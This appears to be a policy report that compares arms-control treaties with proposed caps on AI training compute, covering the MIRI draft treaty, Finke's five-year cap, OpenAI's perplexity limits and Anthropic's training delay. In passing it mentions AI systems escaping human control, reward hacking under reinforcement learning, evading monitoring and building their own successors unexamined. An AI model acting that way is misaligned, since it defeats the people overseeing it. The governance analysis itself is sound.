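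The main case is the INF Treaty. On 10 September 1987, Ronald Reagan met his advisers in Miami to settle how much verification the treaty needed, and the advisers argued over whether the new Soviet leaders meant to cooperate. In Moscow, Mikhail Gorbachev's advisers had been trying to work out how the Iran–Contra scandal and the Republicans' losses in the 1986 elections would affect American policy. Vaynman thinks these doubts probably helped the treaty, because each government had previously had good reason to assume the worst about the other.

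Three shorter cases cover other kinds of rivalry. The 1979 peace treaty between Egypt and Israel was a gamble after a war, and followed food riots in Egypt and a change of government in Israel. The 2015 Iran deal was a bargain between unequal powers, reached after Iran elected a new president. The Lahore Declaration of 1999 was a hedge. Relations between India and Pakistan had improved slightly, both had new leaders, and they agreed on modest steps such as notifying each other of missile tests. The hedge gave them little protection, and within months they were fighting at Kargil in Kashmir.

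The INF case has another possible explanation. Gorbachev's arrival made American officials less sure about Soviet policy, but it also changed that policy. Egel and Vaynman (2021) themselves write in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy* that Soviet leaders came to see less need for military secrecy in the mid-1980s, and that this contributed to their acceptance of intrusive verification. If the change in Soviet policy mattered most, the treaty came about more because a Soviet leader wanted it than because American officials were uncertain. A case in which a new leader kept the old policy and a rival still signed an agreement would be better evidence for the theory.

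Upheaval can also destroy agreements, as it did when Donald Trump left the Iran deal. *Re-election and Renegotiation*, a mathematical model of talks in which one government may lose the next election, finds that the threat of electoral defeat helps negotiations under some conditions and makes them fail under others. Political upheavals are also far more common than arms-control agreements, so most upheavals don't lead to one, even if upheaval makes an agreement more likely.

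If Vaynman is right, rivals agree to lightly monitored limits mainly when they are on fairly good terms. Egel and Vaynman say SALT I and the Moscow Treaty both fit this pattern. Bush's wish in 2002 for a document that would outlive both presidents also sounds like hedging. By 2025, American officials thought Russia had grossly violated New START. A government with that view should want intrusive inspections or no deal, which fits Washington's lack of interest in Putin's offer of another year of the limits without inspections.

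Weak limits can also win support at home from people who want different things. *The Purposes of Arms Control*, an essay on what policymakers hope to achieve, describes three groups. Supporters of disarmament often accept a modest agreement as a first step, while those who seek military advantage treat an agreement as one part of a longer contest. Both can vote for a limit that does little now because they expect different things to follow, as seems to have happened when the Senate approved the Moscow Treaty 95 to 0. The third group wants stability and tends to distrust partial measures, since it regards certain weapons as dangerous in themselves and wants lasting limits on them.

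### What a weaker state gets from a binding text

Russia wanted a treaty in 2002 partly for status and partly to hold later American presidents to the cuts, which would make American forces more predictable. A poorer state that doesn't know how large an arsenal its rival will build has to prepare for more than it may need. A ceiling lets it plan for less, and a binding ceiling also gives it some warning, because a government that wants to withdraw has to give notice.

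The weaker state may have to concede a lot for this. *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* (Weisiger, 2024) describes a trade-off between the gains that rivals share from an agreement and each one's wish for the best terms. A government that seems eager to negotiate invites the other to demand concessions, including on unrelated disputes. Moscow's concessions in 2002 fit this pattern, since Moscow plainly wanted a treaty more than Washington did.

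A numerical limit alone also provides less predictability than it seems to, especially if the rival can store warheads and choose how to count them. Albertson (2026), in *New START might be dead, but legally binding arms control isn’t*, proposes a new American and Russian treaty centred on inspections and information sharing, with numerical limits secondary. This is almost the reverse of the Moscow Treaty, which set a numerical limit but did not require the parties to share information.

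Albertson writes from the American side, where others also see a use for binding agreements. The Arms Control Association's *Life After New START* calls them perhaps the "least implausible option" for what comes next. Egel and Vaynman use the Open Skies Treaty to show what the stronger state can gain. The treaty let its members fly unarmed observation aircraft over each other's territory, and it gave the United States information that it used in responding to Russia's actions in Ukraine in 2014, even though it had doubted Russia's compliance since at least 2010. This kind of predictability comes from the flights and inspections. A treaty without them can still offer recognition, which is probably most of what Russia got from the 2002 treaty.

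### Are such limits too shallow to matter?

All these arguments depend on the assumption that a limit changes what states do. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) gave reasons to doubt this in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* They were answering scholars who had found that states usually keep their treaties, that punishment does little to explain this, and that most breaches come from vague wording or a lack of means to comply.

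Downs and colleagues accepted the finding but not the conclusion. They imagined a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals harms school orchestras. She attends 15 concerts in her own district, which has cut rehearsals, and 15 in a district that has not, and counts about the same number of mistakes in each. But the orchestras that rehearse less may have chosen easier music. States also choose their treaties, so a high rate of compliance may only show that they choose easy ones.

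They measure a treaty's depth by how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. A deeper treaty brings larger gains, but in their model the temptation to cheat grows faster than the gains do. In one example, two countries with tariffs of 100 percent agree to reduce them, and each punishes cheating by raising its tariffs again. Sustaining a 5 percent reduction requires a punishment lasting two periods. Even a permanent punishment cannot sustain a reduction of more than about 37 percent.

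The SALT agreements support their case. When the Interim Agreement froze land-based missile launchers, the United States was building none and the Soviet Union could finish those it had begun. SALT II would have let the number of land-based missiles with multiple warheads grow by 40 percent by 1985, and the total number of nuclear weapons by 50 to 70 percent. The Moscow Treaty, signed six years after the article, is an even better example because it set a limit that both governments already planned to meet.

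Their comparison with a deep treaty is less convincing. They describe the Washington Naval Treaty as the most ambitious arms-control agreement and the one with the most violations. Their examples are a Japanese cruiser 20 percent above its announced size, two American aircraft carriers of about 36,000 tons when the limit was 33,000, and the battleship *Yamato*. But Japan began building the *Yamato* only after the treaty had ended, and the navies did scrap most of the battleships they had promised to scrap, which was the most demanding part of the treaty.

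Downs and colleagues' best evidence comes from outside arms control, in fields where rules became stricter over time. The world trade system authorised sanctions only once in its first decades. When governments agreed on deeper cuts in trade barriers in the 1990s, they also made approval of retaliation automatic unless every member objected. For years oil tankers discharged between three and 30 times the legal amount of oil at sea. After 1978, new rules required separate ballast tanks, and ports could detain a ship that lacked the right certificate, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day. Compliance became almost perfect, but tanks are much easier to inspect than discharges in mid-ocean, so better monitoring explains part of the improvement.

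The INF Treaty and START I required deep cuts but had no formal penalties. Downs and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that the Soviet system that had built those weapons was collapsing, so nobody can say what it would have built without the treaties. They also concede that changes in technology, prices, ideas and domestic conditions have done more to promote cooperation than enforcement and dispute settlement combined.

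Their model has a consequence for reversible cuts that they do not discuss. No court can punish a nuclear power, so the main penalty for exceeding a limit is that the other side re-arms too. A state with warheads in storage can re-arm within months, while one that has destroyed them may need years. Reversibility may therefore help enforce a limit, and could in principle support a deeper one. But it also makes cheating faster, so the net effect depends on whether the other side would notice in time.

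### Binding successors, steadying expectations and preparing the ground

Defenders of modest agreements answer that a treaty can require little when states sign it and become demanding later. Egel and Vaynman argue that agreements made when relations are good can restrain an arms race after relations worsen. Their example is the Vienna Document, a set of European measures for exchanging military information. In 2021 they described it as having survived the quarrel with Russia, but by 2023 Russia was refusing its annual data exchange, according to a report that Albertson cites. A better example is Ronald Reagan's decision to retire a submarine to stay within SALT II, a treaty he had opposed, although the submarine was old and retiring it was a small sacrifice.

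Another reply is that shallow limits can reassure each side about what the other will do. Suppose that two countries each plan to keep 2,000 warheads, but each fears that the other will keep 4,000 and would build more to match it. A treaty setting a ceiling of 2,200 may prevent a build-up that neither wants, even though it requires neither to change its plan. Comparing the ceiling only with the plans would miss this benefit. But each side has to believe that the other will stay under the ceiling, which is hard when nobody can check.

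Egel and Vaynman also dispute the common view that states agree only to what they would do anyway. The Soviet Union broke the terms of SALT II by developing the SS-25 missile and encrypting test data, and it broke the ABM Treaty by building a radar at Krasnoyarsk. These violations suggest that the treaties forbade things Moscow wanted to do. The violations did not immediately end either agreement, and the United States and the Soviet Union went on to negotiate the INF Treaty and START I.

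Finally, a modest agreement may lead to a deeper one. Meyer observes that weak agreements often become more constraining as states that once wanted an easy exit grow more willing to commit. *Conventional Arms Control Agreements in Europe*, a study of 22 agreements on non-nuclear forces, finds that many copied earlier agreements or were formally linked to them. But a speaker in the National Institute for Public Policy's *Proceedings September 2025* calls it a fallacy that negotiations and agreements improve political relations, and blames decades of arms control for leaving the United States with too few weapons and too little capacity to make more.

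The Moscow Treaty is poor evidence for this last reply. New START followed it but built on START I, an earlier and deeper agreement.

### Evidence that could decide between the two views

If treaties only record existing plans, forces should follow the plans governments made before the talks, and a treaty's end should make little difference. If treaties restrain states, some forces should stay smaller than their owners want and grow when the limit ends, even if relations stay the same. If a treaty also binds later governments, one that opposes it should still give up something more valuable than one old submarine.

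The two views also differ on what happens when limits tighten. Downs and colleagues expect deeper cuts to need stronger penalties. If rivals kept several deep agreements for years, with no new means of punishment and no political collapse on either side, that would be strong evidence against this view. To show that a shallow agreement leads to a deeper one, researchers would have to compare rivals that had signed a shallow agreement with similar rivals that had not, because good relations might explain both agreements.

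New START's expiry offers a partial test of whether the treaty restrained the United States. The best evidence would be whether the US Navy reopens the submarine missile tubes it closed to comply. If it does so while relations with Russia are no worse than in 2025, the treaty was keeping the American force smaller than the United States wanted. That would show that New START was a restraint by its last years, but not that it was one in 2010, because China's build-up has since given the United States a new reason to want more weapons.

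## Proposed limits on training compute and how they would end

No international limit on training compute exists, so researchers cannot look for similar evidence about AI. They have proposed several limits but disagree about whether these should be permanent, expire after a few years, or last until AI becomes safer to build. AI companies have begun to announce short delays of their own.

### What a compute cap would count

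Training an AI model means adjusting the billions of numbers inside it, called parameters, until it does well on large amounts of text or on practice tasks. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. A compute cap would limit the FLOP that anyone may use to train one model. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, performs almost 10¹⁵ operations a second, so a single chip would need about 32 years to perform 10²⁴.

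Companies reach a given amount of training compute faster by using thousands of chips at once. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites leaked data indicating that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on around 25,000 older chips for 90 to 100 days. GPT-4 was the first model estimated to have used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and MIRI's *Summary* puts the number of such models at about 30 by 2025.

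Governments worry about what a model can do, which nobody can reliably predict before training or test until the model exists. A developer can, however, calculate training compute in advance. The chips used for training are also expensive and come through a few companies. Nvidia designs most of them, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes them on machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds.

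Compute is an imperfect proxy for capability because developers keep finding ways to get more from each operation. By one common estimate, the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by two-thirds every year. At that rate, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP five years from now would match one that needs 243 times as much today (3⁵). A fixed cap would therefore allow more capable models every year. Company figures also show how loosely compute now tracks capability. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and many far less, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report.

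Some rules use compute only to decide which developers they cover. *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, in The Decoder, reports that Anthropic has proposed American regulation for large companies that train models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Those companies would have to publish safety plans and accept outside testing, but they could train models of any size. Anthropic expects to replace the threshold with capability tests as dangerous models become cheaper to train.

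### Washington and Beijing

An international cap would need the United States and China, and neither government has shown much interest. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slower pace in an essay titled *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The essay set out four levels of possible coordination with China, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons up to a full pause. The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind endorsed it within 48 hours, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?*

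President Trump rejected the idea, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called it an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve American dominance. China has promoted a global organisation for AI cooperation, but cooperating on AI need not involve limiting it.

Some supporters of a limit have therefore asked only for preparation. In July, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing automated AI research. Their letter, printed in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, does not call for a slowdown now. Fist and Khan, in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, make a similar case. They are unsure how serious the risks will be, so they favour measures that would do little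 harm if the fears proved exaggerated.

### A cap with no end date

In 2023, Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil proposed a global compute cap and talks on an international agency to enforce it. The most detailed draft since then comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit. Its researchers think superintelligence, meaning AI much better than people at every cognitive task, would probably cause catastrophe if companies built it with current methods.

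Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, wrote a treaty of 15 articles for the United States and China to lead and other countries to join. It sets these thresholds:

- Training below 10²² FLOP needs no permission.
- Training between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP needs approval and monitoring, with American and Chinese inspectors on site.
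- Training above 10²⁴ FLOP is illegal.
- Post-training, meaning further training of a model after its main training, is illegal above 10²³ FLOP. This limit covers all new training of models older than the treaty.

The post-training limit is lower because an existing model already contains the results of earlier, often much larger training runs. Without this limit, a company could keep improving a 2026 model without ever training a new one.

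These limits would require companies to train models with less compute than they use now. Training GPT-4, released in 2023, took more than ten times the proposed maximum. Companies could keep running their existing models but could not train replacements on the same scale.

Anyone with more computing capacity than 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to move it to a monitored site. A banned training run on 16 unmonitored chips at full speed would take two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. The lower thresholds have less protection, because the same chips would pass 10²² FLOP in about a week and 10²³ in about ten weeks.

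The draft also restricts research on more efficient training methods. Scher and colleagues say such restrictions are normally a bad idea, but think a cap would fail without them. If efficiency kept improving threefold a year, inspectors would have to monitor ever smaller groups of chips and eventually home computers. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the compute needed about sevenfold, roughly as much as two years of ordinary progress.

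The treaty would have no end date. A conference would review it every three years, but the limits would continue whatever the conference did. The United States and China would both have to agree to any permanent change to a threshold. In an emergency, the head of the treaty's technical body could change one immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both governments approved it. If they disagreed, the old threshold would remain, and if some research continued despite the treaty's restrictions, that threshold would allow more capable models each year.

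Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions for lifting the restrictions. Alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, would need to have been solving problems for years, and experts would need to agree that its methods work on superintelligence. Scher and colleagues would also want strong controls on misuse and a single, globally monitored AI project. They say the details remain open to debate, and the treaty would not oblige either government to lift the cap even if these conditions were met.

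Leaving would be harder than under any of the nuclear treaties. Under the Moscow Treaty, for example, a party would have regained its full freedom three months after giving notice. Under this proposal, a state would have to give 12 months' notice, and during that year the other parties could take steps to ensure that it did not keep the capacity to build superintelligence. The state would have to cooperate with those steps and might lose its chips. A separate article allows sanctions against anyone trying to build superintelligence and, as a last resort, cyber or military attacks on the facilities.

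That is consistent with the draft's premise, since a state that left to build superintelligence would endanger everyone. But it would require the United States and China to give up the kind of option that the United States refused to give up in 2002. A government convinced of the danger might accept, but one that only thinks the danger possible would probably want an easier way out. It is also hard to see how the other states could make a departing superpower surrender its data centres.

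The 2025 draft may also be getting out of date. Scher and colleagues warn that if AI can already do much of the work of AI research, governments will have to control the use of existing models as well as the training of new ones. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports a late 2026 estimate by the evaluation group METR that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR attributed much of the change to help from AI. A treaty signed in 2027 might therefore need rules on the use of existing models, which the draft mostly avoids.

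### Conditions for raising the cap

In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) assumes a similar cap is in place and asks when the parties should relax it. He also assumes that China and the NATO countries sign, that some outsiders can still develop advanced AI, and that no member can switch off another's chips. Members would then comply mainly to protect their reputations.

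A "relaxation condition" is an event that triggers an increase in the cap. Finke expects a series of increases, and a large enough one would in effect end the agreement. He judges each type of condition by four criteria. Accuracy is how well the condition tracks the real danger, even if companies try to satisfy it artificially or opponents of AI try to block it. Verifiability is whether everyone can tell that the condition has been met. Sovereignty is how much freedom the condition leaves each state to change its mind, and precedent is how well similar conditions have worked before.

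| Condition | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better preparedness for advanced AI | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| No incidents involving AI | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| None: the cap is permanent | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| A single worldwide AI project | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| A set end date | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
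| Conditions that the parties write later | Not scored | High | Not scored | Medium |

Finke ranks accuracy first, then sovereignty, verifiability and precedent, but gives no weights. If low, medium and high count as 1, 2 and 3, and the criteria have weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1 in that order, progress in preparedness comes first with 23 points out of 30. The absence of incidents gets 21, while a fixed time limit and a permanent cap tie at 19. Preparedness will do well under any scheme that weights accuracy far above the other criteria.

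Some of the scores are doubtful. The paper rates the precedent for a permanent cap as low in its text but medium in its table. The absence of incidents scores high on verifiability, although Finke notes that people may disagree about whether the AI, its user or its manufacturer caused an incident. Someone who wanted to keep the cap could also cause incidents on purpose. One database recorded 370 incidents in 2025, so a condition requiring none might keep the cap in place indefinitely.

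Preparedness, which covers safety research and society's ability to cope with advanced AI, is hard to turn into a rule. The parties could appoint a council of experts to estimate the chance of catastrophe, but governments might weigh the risks differently from the council and resent its power. The parties could instead list technical problems that researchers must solve first, such as proving mathematically that a system will not produce harmful output, but many developers think such proofs are out of reach.

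A practical test would be simpler to write. Finke describes one in which people spent about 3,000 hours trying to make a protected model give harmful answers, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. After the test opened to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. If the parties had raised the cap after the first result, they would have had to reconsider within a week.

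### A cap for five years

Nobody has a satisfactory test of preparedness, so Finke recommends postponing the choice. The cap would last five years, and a new organisation would use that time to propose conditions for raising it. If the parties could not agree on conditions, they could extend the cap by two years or let it end. Any member could leave on four months' notice after extraordinary events.

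Finke's model is the Vienna Convention of 1985 on the ozone layer, which committed its members to research but not to cuts in harmful chemicals. The cuts came two years later in the Montreal Protocol. Finke reverses the order, putting restrictions first and research into when to lift them second, because he thinks AI moves too fast to wait. If governments had failed to agree about the ozone layer, there would have been no restrictions, so the members who wanted them had to persuade the rest. Under the five-year cap, governments that want restrictions would have them from the start but would have to persuade the rest to keep them when the cap ends.

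A member eager to resume training could reject every proposed condition, refuse an extension and wait for the cap to expire. The Non-Proliferation Treaty avoided this problem because its 1995 conference could decide only how long to extend the treaty, not whether to end it. Finke suggests that agreement among some members might be enough, but this would not help much if the member holding out were the United States or China. A stronger rule would keep the cap in force until the parties agreed on conditions, though fewer governments might then sign.

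He gives no particular reason for choosing five years over three or ten. He acknowledges that with any fixed end date, developers who expect the cap to lapse can prepare to expand as soon as it does.

The four-month notice period is based on how quickly a data centre can be built. Suppose a country outside the agreement obtains enough chips to train at the cap and begins to build a data centre. The fastest such project so far took about four months, so a member that gave notice on the first day would be free to exceed the cap just as its rival finished building. If the member took two months to detect the construction, the rival would finish two months before the member was free to exceed the cap. The largest kind of data centre would leave more time, because the fastest planned construction of one takes 12 months.

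The notice period serves opposite purposes in the two drafts. In the MIRI draft, a year's notice gives the other parties time to stop the departing state from building superintelligence. In Finke's draft, four months' notice lets the departing state start before an outsider overtakes it. Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outsider could realistically catch up.

The paper's case rests partly on precedent, but its treaty history is unreliable. Finke presents the Moscow Treaty as START I's successor, but the two were in force together until December 2009. The error matters because the Moscow Treaty's parties could rely on START I's inspections, and a first compute cap would have no older treaty to provide them. Finke also writes that the Washington Naval Treaty had a minimum term of about 14 years and that Japan gave notice under it after 24. Japan actually gave notice after less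 than 13 years.

Other proposals for a temporary limit are less specific about how it would end. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, published a plan in July 2026 to delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Semafor's *View* reports that the plan includes a pause of a couple of years by the United States and China. Continuations' *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence* suggests that the two countries limit the electrical capacity of new data centres instead. This would be a crude measure, since data centres can also serve customers, but it would still slow the growth in computing power that faster AI research depends on.

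### Voluntary pauses in 2026

Two AI companies briefly slowed down in 2026 without a treaty. OpenAI paused its largest training run for a few weeks after finding that its new model, Astra, was extremely good at hacking (Rodriguez 2026, *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*). Then on 30 November, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

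Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay, and that it would give Anthropic time to improve security and alignment. Anthropic will extend the delay if progress by January is not good enough. Amodei called six weeks substantial because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company may lose much of its lead in six weeks, but the delay will hardly slow the industry if Anthropic's rivals keep working.

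Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on making later models more capable. Amodei wants a law that would require a similar wait of 60 to 90 days, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. The purpose is to stop an AI model from building its own successor before people have examined the original model.

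Outsiders cannot check Anthropic's training delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see the day training starts, and that Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough. Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in the share prospectus it filed in October. This is some evidence that the delay is real, because a false statement in a prospectus can have legal consequences, but it also means the November announcement was less new than it seemed.

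The delay resembles the unilateral nuclear pledges of 1991 more than a treaty. Anthropic can reverse it at once, gave rivals no inspection rights, and asked for nothing in return. In June, the company had proposed a conditional pause in which leading laboratories in several countries would stop together, subject to effective verification, according to a summary from Fudan University. Tech Trenches calls that a pledge Anthropic would never have to keep, because at least one rival would always refuse. Since 2025, OpenAI's safety rules have similarly allowed it to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

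After an earlier slowdown at Anthropic, former OpenAI employee Steven Adler told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions". Amodei agrees that companies should not regulate themselves, but considers a full pause neither feasible nor desirable. He argues that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that its benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi asks him whether he would support a pause that included every relevant country. If he would, he and the supporters of a treaty disagree mainly about what is achievable, rather than about the danger itself, as they would if he opposed even that pause.

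### Limits on capability

OpenAI has proposed limiting models by log-perplexity, which is closer to a measure of capability than compute is. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, recommends the measure in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026. Log-perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, its initial training on a large body of data, and a lower score means better predictions. OpenAI's models have improved from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 in 2026.

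Pachocki suggests that companies agree not to pass a certain score until researchers reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. They would then set the next limit and milestone. In Finke's terms, each milestone is a relaxation condition based on preparedness. But PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that Pachocki named no first limit or date. Microsoft's head of AI also objected that companies' scores are not directly comparable.

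Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December. His main objection was that reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results, can greatly increase capability without changing the pretraining score. IT之家 gives his figures for four OpenAI models, with capability scores from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests.

| Model | Pretraining score (lower is better) | Capability score (higher is better) |
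|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. Kaplan also warned that companies could manipulate the measure, and that limiting only pretraining might push them to use more reinforcement learning, which can teach models to chase rewards in unintended ways. He would combine several checks, including testing finished models, testing whether models can evade monitoring, and placing auditors inside the companies.

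His objection applies less directly to a cap on total compute. The MIRI draft counts reinforcement learning as training, so developers could not escape the cap by switching to it, though they might still gain a lot from a small amount of it. But a compute cap misses gains in efficiency. A METR employee, in a personal comment that thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, preferred perplexity to compute alone because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently. Perplexity captures such gains in pretraining. Tests of finished models capture gains from both pretraining and reinforcement learning, but only after someone has built the model.

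The table compares the main proposals and Anthropic's delay with the Moscow Treaty.

| Limit | How long it lasts | How a party can leave | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moscow Treaty | Binding for one day, at the end of 2012 | Three months' notice, no reason needed | Nobody under the treaty itself |
| MIRI draft | No end date; review every three years | 12 months' notice, under supervision | International inspectors and national intelligence agencies |
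| Finke's proposal | Five years, perhaps two more | Four months' notice after extraordinary events | Left to other proposals |
| OpenAI's perplexity limits | Each until researchers reach a milestone | Not yet specified | Not yet specified; companies would share their scores |
| Anthropic's training delay | At least six weeks | Anthropic decides | Nobody outside the company |

### Permanent, conditional or short

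Supporters of a permanent ban argue that some kinds of AI are too dangerous to build at all, and Finke cites the physicist Anthony Aguirre for this view. If a system could escape human control for good, one mistaken decision to lift the limit would be enough to lose control permanently, so any condition for lifting it that companies can game or misjudge adds risk. Under a ban, people could still use less powerful AI for medicine and science. But a permanent ban would continue to block useful systems even if researchers later learned to make them safe.

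Supporters of a conditional ban think its conditions may one day be met, but that nobody can say when. In late 2025 tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it is safe and strong public support for it. According to thezvi's *Quickly, There's No Time*, Paul Christiano, who pioneered the training of AI with human feedback, wants a pause until alignment and security are much better. Scher and colleagues accept that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, but they think alignment could take decades. They argue that a short halt might run out before the work is finished, whereas leaders can always end a long one early.

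That argument assumes that the two governments would agree to end the cap. Under the MIRI draft, either could veto ending it, and the one behind in AI might prefer to keep it whatever the safety research showed. A conditional ban can therefore become permanent in practice, which gives the leading country a reason to hesitate before signing.

Those who favour a short-term limit expect governments to change their minds about AI quickly. Finke thinks governments will want a plausible way out, and that a fixed period is simple to verify and could serve as a stopgap while experts work out better conditions. A short pause might also do little economic harm. Semafor argues that today's models could support years of innovation and economic growth even if development stopped now. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, presents the project's plan as a way to avoid the risks first and then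 get the benefits of growth.

A short cap makes most sense if a few years of research are likely to show when training can safely resume, because the next agreement could then set conditions for resuming it instead of an end date. If the research failed, the governments that feared AI most would have to win support for a new cap, against opposition from rivals and companies that had waited five years for the first one to end.

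## How far the comparison with training compute holds

The proposed compute caps would all leave the world's AI chips intact, much as the Moscow Treaty let the United States and Russia store warheads instead of destroying them. A cap could also have an end date, and governments could in principle agree to one without inspections. But a developer can switch chips back to training much faster than a navy can reload its submarines, and the resulting model remains after the training stops. These differences affect a cap's reversibility, verification and time limit.

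### How fast a developer could exceed a cap

Suppose a company has 100,000 H100 chips in one data centre and complies with a cap by using them only to run existing models for customers. Chips in a large training run never reach full speed, so assume that each performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40 percent of its maximum. Together they perform 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second. If the company decided to break the cap, it would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about seven hours and 10²⁶ FLOP in about 29 days.

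The table repeats this calculation for ceilings from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP, the range in current proposals according to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026). It also includes the largest known data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis. In *Trends in AI* (2026), the research institute Epoch AI puts Colossus 2's capacity at the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s.

| Size of training run | 100,000 H100s | 1.5 million H100s |
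|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 7 hours | 28 minutes |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 3 days | 5 hours |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 29 days | 2 days |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 9 to 10 months | 19 days |

These are minimum times for a developer that has its code and data ready and devotes the whole site to one run. A company that had continued to train smaller models would probably have the code and data ready. Unlike crews uploading warheads, it would not have to transport or mount anything.

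A cap on training compute would also leave far more unused capacity than the Moscow Treaty, and that capacity would exist on the first day of the cap, before anyone bought another chip. The missiles the United States planned to keep under the treaty could have carried a little over twice their planned number of warheads. Epoch AI estimates that training runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense. In nine months, Colossus 2 could perform 1.4 × 10²⁸ FLOP, which is 14,000 times the limit of 10²⁴ in the MIRI draft.

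States could make a reversal slower. Barnett (2026) suggests in *The Closing Window* that, as a last resort, they could switch off or disconnect their chips and let inspectors from rival states confirm it. This would be like storing warheads far from their missiles, but much more expensive. Storing a warhead costs only upkeep, while disconnecting a chip gives up the money it could earn by running existing models.

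### A trained model remains

If a country exceeds a warhead limit for six months and then takes the extra warheads off its missiles, its deployed force returns to what it was before. But a country that exceeds a compute cap for a month and then complies again still has the model it trained, and can use it for years without more training.

Other countries could not be sure that the model was gone even if its owner agreed to delete it. Barnett, who also worked on the MIRI draft, notes that the parameters of the leading open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Developers also make many copies during normal training, because they spread the model across many chips and save it at intervals. A developer could therefore delete every copy and still be unable to prove it, and Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem.

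Running a model also takes much less equipment than training it. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a cluster of a few chips can run it. Inspectors who missed the training would have to look for the model on far smaller groups of machines.

Barnett lists 15 developments that could leave governments unable to restrain AI, and judges how reversible each one is. Barnett classes a government's refusal of inspections as reversible, because the government can change its mind. The spread of chips to unknown locations would be difficult to reverse, and the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model almost impossible. Barnett wants governments to act early, and another researcher might classify some of the 15 differently, but it is hard to dispute that software is easy to copy.

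A compute cap therefore could not apply only on a treaty's last day, as the Moscow Treaty's limit was to, because a developer could train any model before then and keep it. The cap would have to apply continuously, and inspectors would have to detect a violation while the training was still under way. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) also argues that if a monitoring system finds a banned run only after the developer has trained and copied the model, the other side can no longer prevent it. With a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP, inspectors would have 29 days if the developer used 100,000 H100s and two days if it used Colossus 2.

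The asymmetry also supports a reversible cap. A government that regrets restraining training can start again, but it cannot take back a dangerous model it has allowed. This argument is weaker in a competition, because if a rival trained in secret while the cap was in force, lifting the cap would not restore the government's lead.

### The overhang at expiry

Suppose a five-year cap is set at the size of the largest training run possible when it begins, and usable compute grows 2.5-fold a year. When the cap ends, the largest possible run will be about 98 times as big (2.5⁵). The 2.5-fold rate matches Epoch AI's current estimate of annual growth in the computing power of chips sold each quarter. Total capacity also includes older chips, but it would grow at a similar rate if sales kept growing steadily. It grew 2.6-fold in the latest year covered by Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

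Other growth rates give very different results:

| Assumption | Growth per year | Growth over five years |
|---|---|---|
| Annual spending on chips stays flat | Slows over time | About 13-fold |
| Chip sales keep their current growth rate | 2.5-fold | 98-fold |
| Total capacity keeps its latest growth rate | 2.6-fold | 119-fold |
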